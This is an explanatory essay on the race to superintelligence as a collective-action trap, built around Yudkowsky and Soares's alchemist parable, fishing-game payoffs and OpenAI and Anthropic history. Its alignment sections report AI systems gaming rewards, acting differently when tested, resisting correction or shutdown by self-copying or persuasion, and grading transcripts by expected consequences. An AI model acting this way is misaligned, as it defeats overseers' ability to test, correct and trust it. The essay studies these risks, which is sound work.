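# The race to superintelligence as a collective-action trap, and the alchemist parable

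## What is the race to superintelligence, and what is a collective-action trap?

The race to superintelligence is the contest among a small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, to build artificial intelligence (AI) that is much more capable than any human at almost every mental task. Nobody has built it yet. Several of the people trying have publicly warned that it could be catastrophic, and one reason they give for continuing is that somebody worse would otherwise build it first. Critics reply that when everyone reasons this way, everyone gets the outcome they fear. They see this as a collective-action trap, a situation in which each party does what looks best for itself and all end up worse off than if all had held back. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, make this point with a parable about a young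 alchemist in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

### Superintelligence and the alignment problem

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a nearer milestone than superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines it as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. A superintelligence would be well beyond that, perhaps as far ahead of people as people are of fieldmice. Many researchers expect it to follow AGI quickly, because better AI systems can speed up work on algorithms and chips, which in turn yields better systems. This feedback is usually called an intelligence explosion. Sceptics answer that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production, which take time however intelligent the AI is. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers,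 the combined estimate was a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047, and Rendall and colleagues note that estimates of the time until AGI have fallen quickly in recent years.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers intend. The alignment problem is that nobody yet knows how to do this reliably for a superintelligence. Engineers train a modern model rather than writing its behaviour line by line. An automatic procedure adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs score well, and nobody can simply read the system's goals off those numbers. Much of the training works by reward, which is only a stand-in for what people want, so a capable system may find a way to collect the reward that its trainers did not intend. It may also do what they want for reasons they would not like, since many different goals can produce the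 same good behaviour in training and lead to different behaviour only when circumstances change. Tests do not reliably catch these problems, because frontier systems can often recognise a test and sometimes act differently in one.

Today's misbehaving chatbots are mostly a nuisance, but the argument is that a similar failure in a superintelligence would be deadly, even if the machine were neither malicious nor conscious. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, more power and no risk of being shut down. A superintelligence whose goals differed from ours would therefore have reason to gather resources and resist correction, and it would be better at resisting than people would be at correcting it. It could copy itself across the internet or persuade someone to leave it switched on. People would then die as a side effect, because the system used up things they need to live. Rendall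 and colleagues quote the physicist Stephen Hawking's comparison with an engineer who has nothing against ants but floods an anthill to build a hydroelectric dam. Yudkowsky and Soares go furthest. They think present training methods are vanishingly unlikely to produce goals that align with human values, and that humanity would lose the resulting conflict.

Critics dispute different steps of this argument. The political scientist James Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define something that supposedly nobody can yet conceive of. Some philosophers think a sufficiently intelligent system would come to see what is right, though others disagree, and a system might see what is right without caring about it. The science writer Adam Becker, reviewing Yudkowsky and Soares in *The Atlantic*, complained that they had made no evidence-based scientific case. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, one of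 the leading AI companies, makes a more practical objection in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He rejects the picture of a cosmic dice roll with fixed odds, arguing that the risk depends on how carefully developers train, inspect and restrain their systems, and that the right choices could make it very small.

Expert opinion does not settle the matter. In the same 2023 survey, according to Rendall and colleagues, 40% of the researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI, superintelligent or not, would emerge by 2043. Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence that year, found it hard to be extremely confident either that such systems pose a large threat to human survival or that they pose none. That seems about right, and it is enough for the argument about the race, which requires only a danger big enough that all the competitors would prefer everyone to slow down.

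### Who is competing in late 2026

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. In the United States the main ones are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Google, which makes Gemini. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI are also spending heavily to keep up. The Chinese field is more crowded. *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*, in Hindustan Times, lists three conglomerates (Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance) and four smaller companies (DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai). It reports that Chinese models have been around six months behind American ones for some time. In June 2026 Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable, then the most advanced American model, in early 2027. Tang Jie, who heads Z.ai, replied that it would not take that long.

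He may be wrong, because the United States has since tightened its controls on advanced chips. Chinese developers had found ways around the older rules. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think-tank, estimates that they get nearly a quarter of their computing power by renting it remotely and another fifth from smuggled chips. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to have stockpiles of chips to draw on. The smaller companies make no profit and must keep releasing models to raise money.

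The US and Chinese governments also have a stake. President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and in 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to get to AGI first. The Chinese government's aims are harder to read, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that it is bent on racing to superintelligence at all. Both sides have shown some signs of second thoughts. On 20 November 2026, a day after meeting Xi Jinping, Trump said the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI (jacquesthibs 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). Four days before that, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published a warning that an intelligence explosion might threaten human survival. Neither the Chinese record of the meeting nor the *Qiushi* article commits anyone to slowing down.

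The autumn's most striking sign of the pace of AI progress was a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, released on 20 November 2026 by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, was one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Alpöge worked with an internal version of Claude, which he said "far outpaced me near the finish line", in a note quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct within a day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

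The AI had help from Alpöge, who says he steered the project towards a promising approach. The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether its million-dollar prize applies. The Fields medallist James Maynard pointed out that no human yet fully understands the proof, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Still, the blogger thezvi noted in *AI #196* that Anthropic had used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines by Thanksgiving. In the same issue he covered two further releases, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini Neon, almost as an afterthought.

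Developers have also slowed down in at least one case. Anthropic postponed the start of the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, to improve its security and alignment work. It will wait longer if those are not ready by then, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Smaller-scale research inside the company continues.

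### Two boats and one stock of fish

Two boats that fish the same bay can face a collective-action problem. Suppose that if both hold back, the stock stays healthy and yields 12 tonnes a year, 6 for each boat. If one boat fishes hard, the stock shrinks and the yearly yield drops to 10 tonnes, but that boat takes 8 of them. If both fish hard, the yield falls to 6 tonnes, 3 for each boat. The numbers are invented, and only their ranking matters. Each cell of the table gives boat A's catch first and boat B's second.

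| | Boat B holds back | Boat B fishes hard |
|---|---|---|
| **Boat A holds back** | 6, 6 | 2, 8 |
| **Boat A fishes hard** | 8, 2 | 3, 3 |

Boat A's captain cannot control what boat B does. If B holds back, A lands 6 tonnes by holding back and 8 by fishing hard. If B fishes hard, A lands 2 tonnes by holding back and 3 by fishing hard. In game theory, a player's best response is the choice that gives them the best outcome, given what the other player does. Fishing hard is A's best response to both of B's choices, and because the table is symmetrical, the same is true for B.

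An equilibrium is a combination of choices in which neither player can gain by changing their own choice alone. Only one of the four cells qualifies, the one where both captains fish hard and get 3 tonnes each. From 6 and 6, either captain can gain 2 tonnes by switching to hard fishing. From either of the lopsided cells, the captain with 2 tonnes can get 3 by switching. From 3 and 3, a captain who switches alone drops to 2, so both keep fishing hard. Each ends up with half of the 6 tonnes they could have had, although neither has miscalculated.

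A game with this structure is a prisoner's dilemma. The selfish choice is each side's best response whatever the other does, but both sides prefer mutual restraint to mutual selfishness. The name comes from a story about two arrested suspects. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, although both would get shorter sentences if both kept quiet than if both confessed. Not every collective-action trap has this form, and in some, mutual restraint is stable once each side trusts the other.

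Two works of the 1960s made the idea famous. Mancur Olson, an economist, argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people with a common interest will often fail to act on it, because each has to supply all of his own contribution but gets only a small share of the benefit it produces. The problem gets worse as the group grows, unless somebody can compel the members or reward them separately. Garrett Hardin, a biologist, described herders on a shared pasture in "The Tragedy of the Commons" (1968). Each herder keeps the whole value of an extra animal but shares the damage from overgrazing with the others. If there are ten herders and an extra animal does five animals' worth of damage, its owner gains a whole animal and bears only half an animal's worth of the damage, so he adds it, and the other nine do the same.

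The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found many groups that had avoided ruin, some of them for centuries, though Hardin's readers often took it to be the normal result. Her *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes a fishery at Alanya in Turkey, where the fishers listed the fishing spots, assigned them by lot each September, and moved along one spot every day so that everyone got a turn at the good ones. Cheating was easy to notice because the fisher whose turn it was would be there and have reason to object. Ostrom also described fisheries that failed, including one further along the same coast. The groups that lasted tended to have a clear membership, rules that the users had helped to make, some way of watching one another, and penalties that started small.

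Arrangements like these work by changing the numbers in the table. Say the two captains agree that a boat which fishes hard must give up 3 tonnes. If the other captain holds back, fishing hard now leaves a captain with 5 tonnes, compared with 6 for restraint. If the other captain fishes hard, it leaves him with nothing, compared with 2 for restraint. Holding back is now the better choice in both cases, provided that cheating is detected often enough. Cheating on an honest partner gains 2 tonnes, so a 3-tonne penalty deters it only if the cheat expects to be caught and penalized more than two times in three.

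AI developers do not have much of this machinery yet. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI complains that it has to make consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other companies keep to comparable standards. A captain who holds back without being able to see the other boat's nets has the same problem. In September 2026 OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety and security work, and it says the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. On Olson's reasoning, it should help that there are few frontier developers. But the Alanya fishers took years of trial and error to settle their rules, and their failures were not deadly, as failures with superintelligence could be.

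The claim about the race is that each developer hurries because it expects that slowing down would let a rival reach superintelligence first. Hurrying leaves less time to work out how to keep such a system under control, which endangers all the developers, including whoever wins. Whether the payoffs in AI come in the same order as those in the fishing table is a separate question.

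## What happens in the alchemist parable, and how well does it fit AI?

The young alchemist in Yudkowsky and Soares's parable faces a harsher version of the boat captains' problem, because he could get himself and everyone in his hometown killed, while a captain who fishes too hard loses part of his catch. The parable appears in "An Alchemy, Not a Science", chapter 11 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

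### The young man and his sister

The alchemists in the story know that heating or mixing certain substances gives certain results, but they cannot explain why. The King wants someone to turn lead into gold, and he will fund an attempt by anyone who can already make aqua regia, an acid that dissolves gold. An alchemist who succeeds marries the princess and wins riches for his hometown, but if he fails, the King executes him and everyone in the town.

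One young man has found that his lead, when he heats it, "starts to look brassy". He decides to go to the King, for these reasons:

- He feels that he is close.
- Someone else will go if he does not.
- The others are less skilled than he is, and more selfish.
- The prize would do great good.
- The town's elders never agree, and a ban would cost too much.
- No principle of alchemy proves that he must fail.

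The alchemist reads too much into the brassy colour. Lead heated in air turns yellowish because its surface combines with oxygen, but the yellow substance is no closer to gold than the lead was. His skill with aqua regia is real, but knowing how to dissolve gold is not much help in making it. And people without a theory can hardly prove that anything is impossible, so he would have no proof that the task was hopeless even if it was.

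His claim about the other alchemists is harder to dismiss, because it may well be true. If a clumsier man from the same town is about to set off, the town is in danger even if our alchemist stays home. Whether our alchemist should go depends on how much better his chances are and whether the clumsier man would give up on hearing that he had gone.

His sister says that, as things stand, there is "no winner of this competition except Death". She suggests that he instead ask the elders to stop every alchemist, himself included, and to lock up the ingredients. If they refuse, he may still plan to go.

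She is asking him for a conditional commitment, a promise to hold back if the others do, so he would not be staying at home while a rival goes. If he is going only because a worse alchemist would go in his place, a ban on everyone gives him what he wants, and he loses very little by asking for it. So "someone else will go" may be a reason to go when there is no ban, but it is no reason to oppose one. He could still object that a ban would deprive the town of the prize, but that objection assumes he would probably win it, and it is no longer about the other alchemists. He also can't be sure that the elders would refuse until somebody asks them.

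The King's bargain has a real precedent. In 1596, Georg Honauer, a goldsmith and alchemist, entered the service of Duke Friedrich I of Württemberg, claiming that he could turn iron into gold. According to the Science History Institute, he died in April 1597, in his mid-twenties, on a specially built "Iron Gallows" in Stuttgart. Honauer risked his own life, but the young man in the parable also risks the lives of neighbours who never agreed to it.

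### A chapter about missing science

Yudkowsky and Soares use the story mainly to argue that AI developers have no science of alignment, and only secondarily to make a point about the race. The book's official website lists some of the questions answered in the chapter, *An Alchemy, Not a Science*, and none of them is about competition. The questions are how ready AI companies are to solve the alignment problem, where interpretability research (the attempt to read and understand what goes on inside AI systems) fits in, and whether people can simply direct AI to solve the problem for them.

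In the chapter, Yudkowsky and Soares criticize developers' plans as vague, including plans to make AI care about truth and to have AI work out how to align superintelligence. They write that engineers who respect a problem do not talk like this, but that "the alchemists of old" did when they announced grand principles for turning lead into gold. Clara Collier quotes the passage and objects to it in *More Was Possible*, her review for the magazine *Asterisk*. Steven Adler accepts the comparison in his review, also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He writes that rocket scientists can navigate precisely even to places they have never been, whereas AI companies are "still practicing alchemy" when they try to aim their systems at particular goals.

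On another page of the official site, *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI researchers unfavorably with the operators of the Chernobyl nuclear reactor. The operators had a device whose theory was well understood and careful safety manuals, though they neglected the manuals. Nobody could write such a manual for a modern AI system, because nobody understands its internal workings well enough.

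The young man thinks it matters who goes, because he is more skilled and less selfish than the others. But if no alchemist has any idea how to make gold, the town dies whichever of them goes to the King. Yudkowsky and Soares draw the same conclusion about well-meaning AI companies, writing that an AI's preferences "aren't sneezed onto it by whoever's standing closest". They call the race to superintelligence a "suicide race", meaning one in which everyone loses, including whoever wins.

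The conclusion depends on the claim about the science. If careful training and inspection can greatly reduce the danger, as Amodei believes, then it matters a good deal who builds superintelligence, and the young man's remark about his rivals becomes a serious argument. The parable can't settle which view is right, because its readers know from the start that heating lead will never make gold and that being a better alchemist therefore doesn't help.

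### What reviewers made of the parables

The book reached the *New York Times* bestseller list for 5 October 2025, and reviews were mixed. *The New Yorker* listed it among the year's best books so far. In the *New York Times*, Stephen Marche compared it to a Scientology manual. The psychologist Gary Marcus, writing in *The Times Literary Supplement*, found it thoughtful and entertaining but deeply flawed, and thought readers should approach it very skeptically.

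Many of the book's chapters open with a parable. The AI news site Transformer, in its *Book Review*, judged these stories "often effective at conveying the point but needlessly self-referential". It gave the example of a story in which gods who each sponsor a kind of creature laugh at the god of the apes for betting on brains. The story breaks off to assure readers that it is just a parable and nothing like it ever happened. Scott Alexander quoted the same story at length in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* and seems to have enjoyed it, calling the parables cute. *Publishers Weekly* thought some of the parables and analogies worked less well than others, but described the book as a frightening warning that people should reckon with.

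Others made a more basic complaint about the book's evidence. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* said the book offered "a daisy chain of thought experiments" instead of the extraordinary evidence that an extraordinary claim needs. Matthew Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), of the AI company Mechanize, called their reply *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. It begins by saying that their critics tell them their work will destroy the world, which puts them in roughly the young man's position.

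The parable works better as a test of the excuse "a worse person would do it anyway" than as evidence that AI is dangerous, because its events are invented. The excuse fails for the young man in the story, so anyone else who uses it has to explain how their own case differs, which they could do in several ways.

### Matching the story to AI

Yudkowsky and Soares themselves compare AI developers with alchemists. Most of the other matches in the table are interpretations, though some follow closely from what they say about AI elsewhere.

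| In the story | In AI | Whose match |
|---|---|---|
| Alchemists with recipes but no theory | Developers who can train powerful systems but cannot reliably set their goals | Yudkowsky and Soares's own |
| Making aqua regia | Impressive results that attract funding | Interpretation |
| Lead that looks brassy | Systems that behave well so far | Interpretation |
| The King | Investors, customers and governments that pay for AI | Interpretation |
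| The princess and the riches | Profit, fame and the good that superintelligence might do | Interpretation |
| The execution of the town | Human extinction | Interpretation, close to their argument |
| The elders | Governments acting together | Interpretation, close to their proposal |
| The locked ingredients | Monitored chips and restricted research | Interpretation, close to their proposal |

AI developers passed their equivalent of the aqua regia test long ago. Their systems write software and prove theorems, and investors fund further development because of these results. The results show that developers can make AI more capable, but they don't show whether anyone can choose what a far more capable system will pursue.

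The brassy lead is a more contentious match. Collier points out that developers have had some success in correcting bad behaviour. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, under the name Sydney, sent jealous, angry messages to a journalist. By the time of her review, ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users and such open hostility was extremely rare. This could be early progress, or only a surface change like the lead's new colour. Collier agrees that the methods used to correct a chatbot may not work on much more capable systems, but she objects that Yudkowsky and Soares never mention that these methods worked on the chatbot.

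The King is the part of the parable that fits AI worst. He funds the attempts and sets the punishment for failure, and he could cancel both at any time. Investors, customers and governments fund AI, but the danger comes from the machine, so no investor can promise that people will be spared if things go wrong. Investors do have a better reason to stop than the King, because a failure would endanger them too, while he loses nothing when an alchemist fails except perhaps some taxpayers.

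To fit AI, the town in the parable also has to stand for the whole world. In the story, an alchemist from somewhere else can fail without harming the young man's neighbours. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, everywhere, so a ban that covered only some developers, whether American or Chinese, would not be enough.

### The King announced the penalty

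Everyone in the parable knows what will happen if they fail, but nobody has that certainty about AI. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Jakub Kraus (2025) asks how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned system would manage to overthrow humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds one. He does not think Yudkowsky and Soares settle any of these questions. They rely on a comparison between training an AI and natural selection, which produced humans with many wants besides having children. But Kraus points out that no engineer supervised natural selection, pausing it to run tests and make changes. A misaligned system would also have to get past people's defences. AI companies could guard their systems against theft, laboratories could tighten their security, and cheaper AI models could monitor a powerful one for signs of plotting.

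Kraus also finds the book's imagined world implausibly passive about AI. Yudkowsky and Soares tell a long story about an AI called Sable, which can solve the Riemann Hypothesis by the end of its training. Its makers do no real safety testing, and the world has no meaningful AI regulation. Kraus notes that real developers already have to comply with laws such as Europe's AI Act, and he thinks visible disruption, such as job losses or deepfake scams, could alarm the public and push governments to do more. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that alarm may grow, but they doubt that humanity responds well to shocks.

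Changing Lanes' *Book Review* makes the doubt more precise by laying out the book's argument as a chain of five premises: superintelligence would develop preferences of its own, these would conflict with ours, it would therefore try to get rid of us, it would succeed, and we could not learn to manage the danger by trial and error. If any premise is false, the argument fails. If, for illustration, each premise has a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is about 59%. At 70% each, it is about 17%.

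When the review first came out, the author thought the claim about preferences was the weakest. He argued that a chess program defends its queen without wanting anything, and he saw no reason why a more general problem-solver had to be different. He has since changed his view a little. In an experiment that Anthropic reported in 2026, AI models graded the same transcripts under two conditions. When the models learned that a negative grade would lead to "punishment" for whoever had produced the transcript, they gave positive grades about 74% of the time. When they learned that a positive grade would lead to the punishment, the share fell to 3%. He concludes that these models were choosing grades based on the consequences they expected, which he calls a gesture towards having a goal.

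A defender of the parable can answer that the young man should talk to the elders even if he isn't certain. Even a one-in-six chance that the King meant it would be an alarming risk to take with a town. Alexander, who puts the probability of an AI catastrophe below 25%, says it is hard to get the chance of the full nightmare in the next decade under 5 or 10% without straining. Many people who disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares about the odds could therefore still agree with the sister.

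This answer seems right, but it does not remove the difference. As the danger shrinks, the benefits of the prize and the drawbacks of a ban both count for more. A developer who honestly puts the risk at one in a thousand, and expects to cure diseases if things go well, is not making the young man's mistake, though he may be wrong about the odds. The sister's job is also harder in the real case, because she has to convince the elders that the danger is real before she can ask them to act.

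### Alchemists could never make gold

Heating lead cannot turn it into gold, but nobody has shown that alignment is impossible. Many AI researchers consider this the most unfair part of the comparison. Collier says that most people working on the problem expect AI to improve gradually, so that future systems will be similar enough to present ones for today's research to help. If they are right, developers will have more than one attempt at alignment. Kraus adds that AI may speed up the research, because developers could use each generation of systems to make the next one safer.

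Lead can be turned into gold by removing three protons from each atom, since lead has 82 and gold has 79. In 2025, physicists on the ALICE experiment at CERN reported that near misses between fast-moving lead nuclei had done this, making some trillionths of a gram of gold. The young man was right that it could be done, but the science he needed was several centuries away, and he could not have learned that from anything in his workshop.

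Yudkowsky and Soares take a similar position on alignment. They predict extinction if superintelligence is built with anything like current techniques and understanding, so they can accept that alignment is possible and still call today's developers alchemists. But they have to show that the gap is too wide to close in time, and the history of alchemy makes that harder to argue.

Collier notes that real alchemists made far fewer grand pronouncements than the book suggests. Their texts were "painfully specific and process oriented", and Isaac Newton's alchemical writings read much like his physics. According to Puca in *The Alchemist's Problem*, historians of science have spent four decades discrediting the picture of the alchemist as a bearded fool at his crucible. Some of the alchemists' patient work with acids, metals and furnaces contributed to what became chemistry. An optimist might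 say that sciences begin this way and that AI is at the same stage.

Real alchemists could fail and try again, and over the centuries their failures added up to knowledge. If every failed attempt to make gold had destroyed a town, the alchemists would have died out long before they could develop chemistry. The disagreement is therefore about whether AI developers can learn from failures that they survive. Yudkowsky and Soares say the failures that matter will come only with a system strong enough to kill everyone, and that testing weaker systems is like testing a spacecraft on Earth. Adler uses the same comparison. The Mars Polar Lander seems to have crashed because engineers could only approximate Martian conditions beforehand, but a space agency can pay for another try.

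Kraus replies that Yudkowsky and Soares do not make clear why they expect a clean break between systems weak enough to study safely and the first system that could kill everyone. This is a good question, and the parable does not help answer it, because the King's test has no intermediate stages at which the young man might learn something.

### AI pays at every step

The King gives his prize only for gold, but AI developers earn more with each improvement, because their products sell very well long before anybody builds a superintelligence.

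Yudkowsky and Soares offer a separate image for this towards the end of the book. In the passage, as quoted by Transformer, they ask the reader to imagine every competing AI company "climbing a ladder in the dark". At each rung but the top one, a company gets five times as much money, from 10 billion dollars to 50 billion, then 250 billion, then 1.25 trillion. If anyone reaches the top rung, "the ladder explodes and kills everyone". Nobody knows where the ladder ends. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that the next rung may well bring fame and riches, but they argue that if people cannot stop climbing while they are unsure, they "predictably die".

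Suppose, for illustration, that each rung has a one-in-ten chance of causing the explosion. A company that thinks of the explosion as merely losing its money will want to climb at every rung, because a nine-in-ten chance of having five times as much is worth 4.5 times what it has now. But the chance of surviving seven rungs is slightly under a half, and the chance of surviving 22 is about one in ten.

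The steady payments make the alchemist a poor match for AI companies, but they also make the companies' situation worse than his. He has to make one frightening decision and can see the penalty, while a company on the ladder makes a series of decisions that each look reasonable. Each time a rung proves safe, the people who warned about it look foolish. The company also has rivals a rung above or below it, and it would lose more money by stopping now than it would have a year ago.

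The ladder comparison also depends on climbers being unable to see the rungs above them. If researchers can learn something from each more capable system about the ones that come next, then stopping for good at the present rung may be needlessly cautious. They could instead climb slowly and study each system before building the next. Each rung also brings in money that could pay for research into what later systems will do, though companies in a race might not spend it that way.

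### A town has elders

In the parable, the sister can go to the elders, who have authority over all the alchemists in town and can lock a cupboard. No government has that kind of authority over both American and Chinese developers.

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to make up for this with a treaty. An international authority would monitor every collection of AI chips more powerful than eight of the best chips of 2024. The treaty would make it illegal to publish research into more efficient and powerful AI techniques. If a country outside the treaty insisted on building a dangerous data centre, the others would destroy it as a last resort, even if that country threatened nuclear war. Alexander thinks the major powers could run such a regime once they had agreed on it, since they have managed arms control before, but he thinks the book glosses over how to get them to agree.

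They want political leaders to signal that they are open to a treaty, because if enough powers say they are willing to stop, no country has to fear falling behind by agreeing. They want everyone else to vote, protest and talk about the issue. On their website, they say that the main obstacle is world leaders who have not yet understood the danger, and that stopping "might not even be all that hard".

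That last claim looks too hopeful. Leaders could understand the danger and still suspect each other of cheating. The parable includes a version of this problem, since the young man says that the elders never agree, and his sister tells him to ask them anyway. Her advice is good in the real case too, because asking takes little effort and he keeps the right to go if they refuse. But the elders can enforce an agreement by locking a cupboard, while enforcing one on AI could risk a war. The story shows clearly why an agreement would be worth having, but it leaves out most of what makes one hard to enforce.

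### A djinn and an owl

Other writers have told stories about people who seek a power they cannot control, and some of these stories cover points that the alchemist parable leaves out.

The Changing Lanes review begins with a parable, written as a parody. An adventurer finds a djinn sealed in a brass vessel in a ruined vault. The djinn could end wars, cure plagues and make the desert bloom, but an old sage warns her that it would grant these wishes and then kill everyone. She asks why it would want to, and whether she could test it first with small requests or bind other djinn to restrain it. The sage cuts her off each time, and finally just repeats that if she breaks the seals, everyone dies.

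The adventurer has no rival, so her story is not about a race. But she doubts the sage's warning and asks good questions, which the young alchemist never gets to ask because the King has already announced the penalty. An AI developer who hears the book's warning is in a position more like the adventurer's than the young alchemist's. As far as the adventurer can tell, the sage may be right, and his refusal to explain himself makes her more likely to open the vessel.

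The philosopher Nick Bostrom opened his book *Superintelligence* (2014) with a fable about sparrows. Tired of building nests on their own, they decide that an owl would be a great help and that they should look for an owl's egg or an abandoned chick. A fretful sparrow, Scronkfinkle, asks whether they should first learn to tame an owl. The elder bird, Pastus, says that finding an egg will be hard enough and that they can think about taming later. The flock flies off to search. Two or three sparrows stay behind to work on taming and soon find it very difficult, especially without an owl to practise on.

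The sparrows in this fable get into danger because finding the owl is the more exciting job and everyone assumes that the rest can wait. None of them is selfish, and no other flock is looking for eggs, so a ban on rivals would not help. The elder is no help either, since he is leading the search, and the alchemist's sister might find that her own elders had already put money into the expedition. She also does not mention that the birds who stay behind need an owl to learn how to tame one. AI developers give a similar reason for building more capable systems before anyone has solved alignment.

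## Why do people who fear superintelligence build it anyway?

The young alchemist has several reasons for going to the King, but AI developers who fear superintelligence rely mostly on one of them, that someone worse will go if they do not. Developers seldom give the whole argument in one place. Pieced together from what they have said, it looks like this:

1. Somebody will build superintelligence whatever we do.
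2. Whoever builds it first will shape what follows.
3. We would be more careful than the likely alternative.
4. We can influence the outcome only from the front.
5. Therefore we should be at the front.

Nobody can yet check the forecasts that somebody will build superintelligence and that the first builder will shape what follows. People who say "We would be more careful" are judging both themselves and a rival they may know only from the outside. The claim that influence requires being inside a leading company is easier to test, because people can look at whether outside researchers and officials ever change what those companies do.

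The conclusion depends on the forecast that somebody will build superintelligence anyway. If nobody else would, even a very careful builder would be creating the danger. The forecast need not be certain, but superintelligence has to be likely enough, and near enough, that one company's restraint would delay it only a little. The conclusion also depends on the company's judgement that it is more careful than its rivals, since otherwise the world gains nothing when it takes their place. Finally, it depends on the claim that only builders have influence, because a company that could do as much good by lobbying, or by studying other people's models, would not have to build its own.

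The argument doesn't need the claim about whoever gets there first if something else makes a leading position valuable, such as access to the best models for research. It also depends on who "the likely alternative" is. If five developers differ in how careful they are, four of them can truthfully say they are more careful than at least one other.

### Someone other than Google

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he had been thinking about whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI, with a nonprofit holding the technology on behalf of the world. The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against Altman, and *OpenAI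 Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes it with many others.

Altman already took the danger seriously. Three months earlier he had written on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In June he sent Musk a fuller plan. The mission would be "to create the first general AI" and use it to empower individuals, with safety as "a first-class requirement". A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world, and five people would decide what that meant when it was not obvious. Altman proposed Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar, Dustin Moskovitz and himself, and Musk replied, "Agree on all".

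Google worried them because it owned DeepMind, the AI company that Demis Hassabis sold to it in January 2014 (Fortune, *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma*, 2026). In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Two of his co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, recalled his concern that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. This is a fear about who would control the AI, rather than a fear that nobody could. A dictator would need an AI that obeys him. If alignment is as hard as Yudkowsky and Soares think, neither DeepMind nor Altman's five trustees could have used a superintelligence to rule the world.

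The public announcement on 11 December 2015 did not mention Google or a race. OpenAI (2015) said it was hard to predict when human-level AI might arrive, and that when it did, it would be important to have a leading research institution that could put "a good outcome for all over its own self-interest". The founders hoped their nonprofit would become such an institution. They promised to share any patents with the world and to encourage researchers to publish their work.

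In private, OpenAI's founders were competing from the start. In November Musk told Brockman to announce commitments of much more than $100 million, "to avoid sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending", and OpenAI announced $1 billion. On launch day Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI a massive counteroffer, and by the next day OpenAI had raised each founding team member's salary by $100,000. Two months later Musk guessed that DeepMind's chance of success would probably pass 10% within two or three years, and added that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". That rule may be sensible for one company, but if every company follows it, they will all hurry more than the facts warrant.

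### Anthropic's calculated bet

Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. The company explained its reasons in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which depends much less than Altman's email on getting there first. Anthropic wrote that a major reason it exists is that safety researchers need to work on frontier models. Some of the worst problems might appear only in systems close to human level. Some safety methods, such as having two AI systems debate each other while a person judges, work only on large models. Researchers also need to see how their methods hold up as models grow, and if large models turn out to be very dangerous, researchers will probably need large models to prove it.

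Anthropic acknowledged that safety-minded research might speed up the arrival of dangerous systems, but said that too much caution could leave the most safety-minded researchers studying models far behind the frontier. The company also warned that rapid progress might set off races in which companies or nations release untrustworthy systems.

A company one step behind the leader could do nearly all of the same research, and for a while Anthropic did something similar. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began deploying Claude only after the gap between Claude and the best publicly available systems had narrowed.

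A more recent version of the argument appears in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which describes the character and values the company wants its models to have. Anthropic calls its strategy "a calculated bet" and reasons that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused laboratories at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety. The strategy therefore depends on a forecast that Anthropic does not defend there. The company also concedes that "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably be developing AI with more caution and less commercial pressure, but says it still takes full responsibility for its actions.

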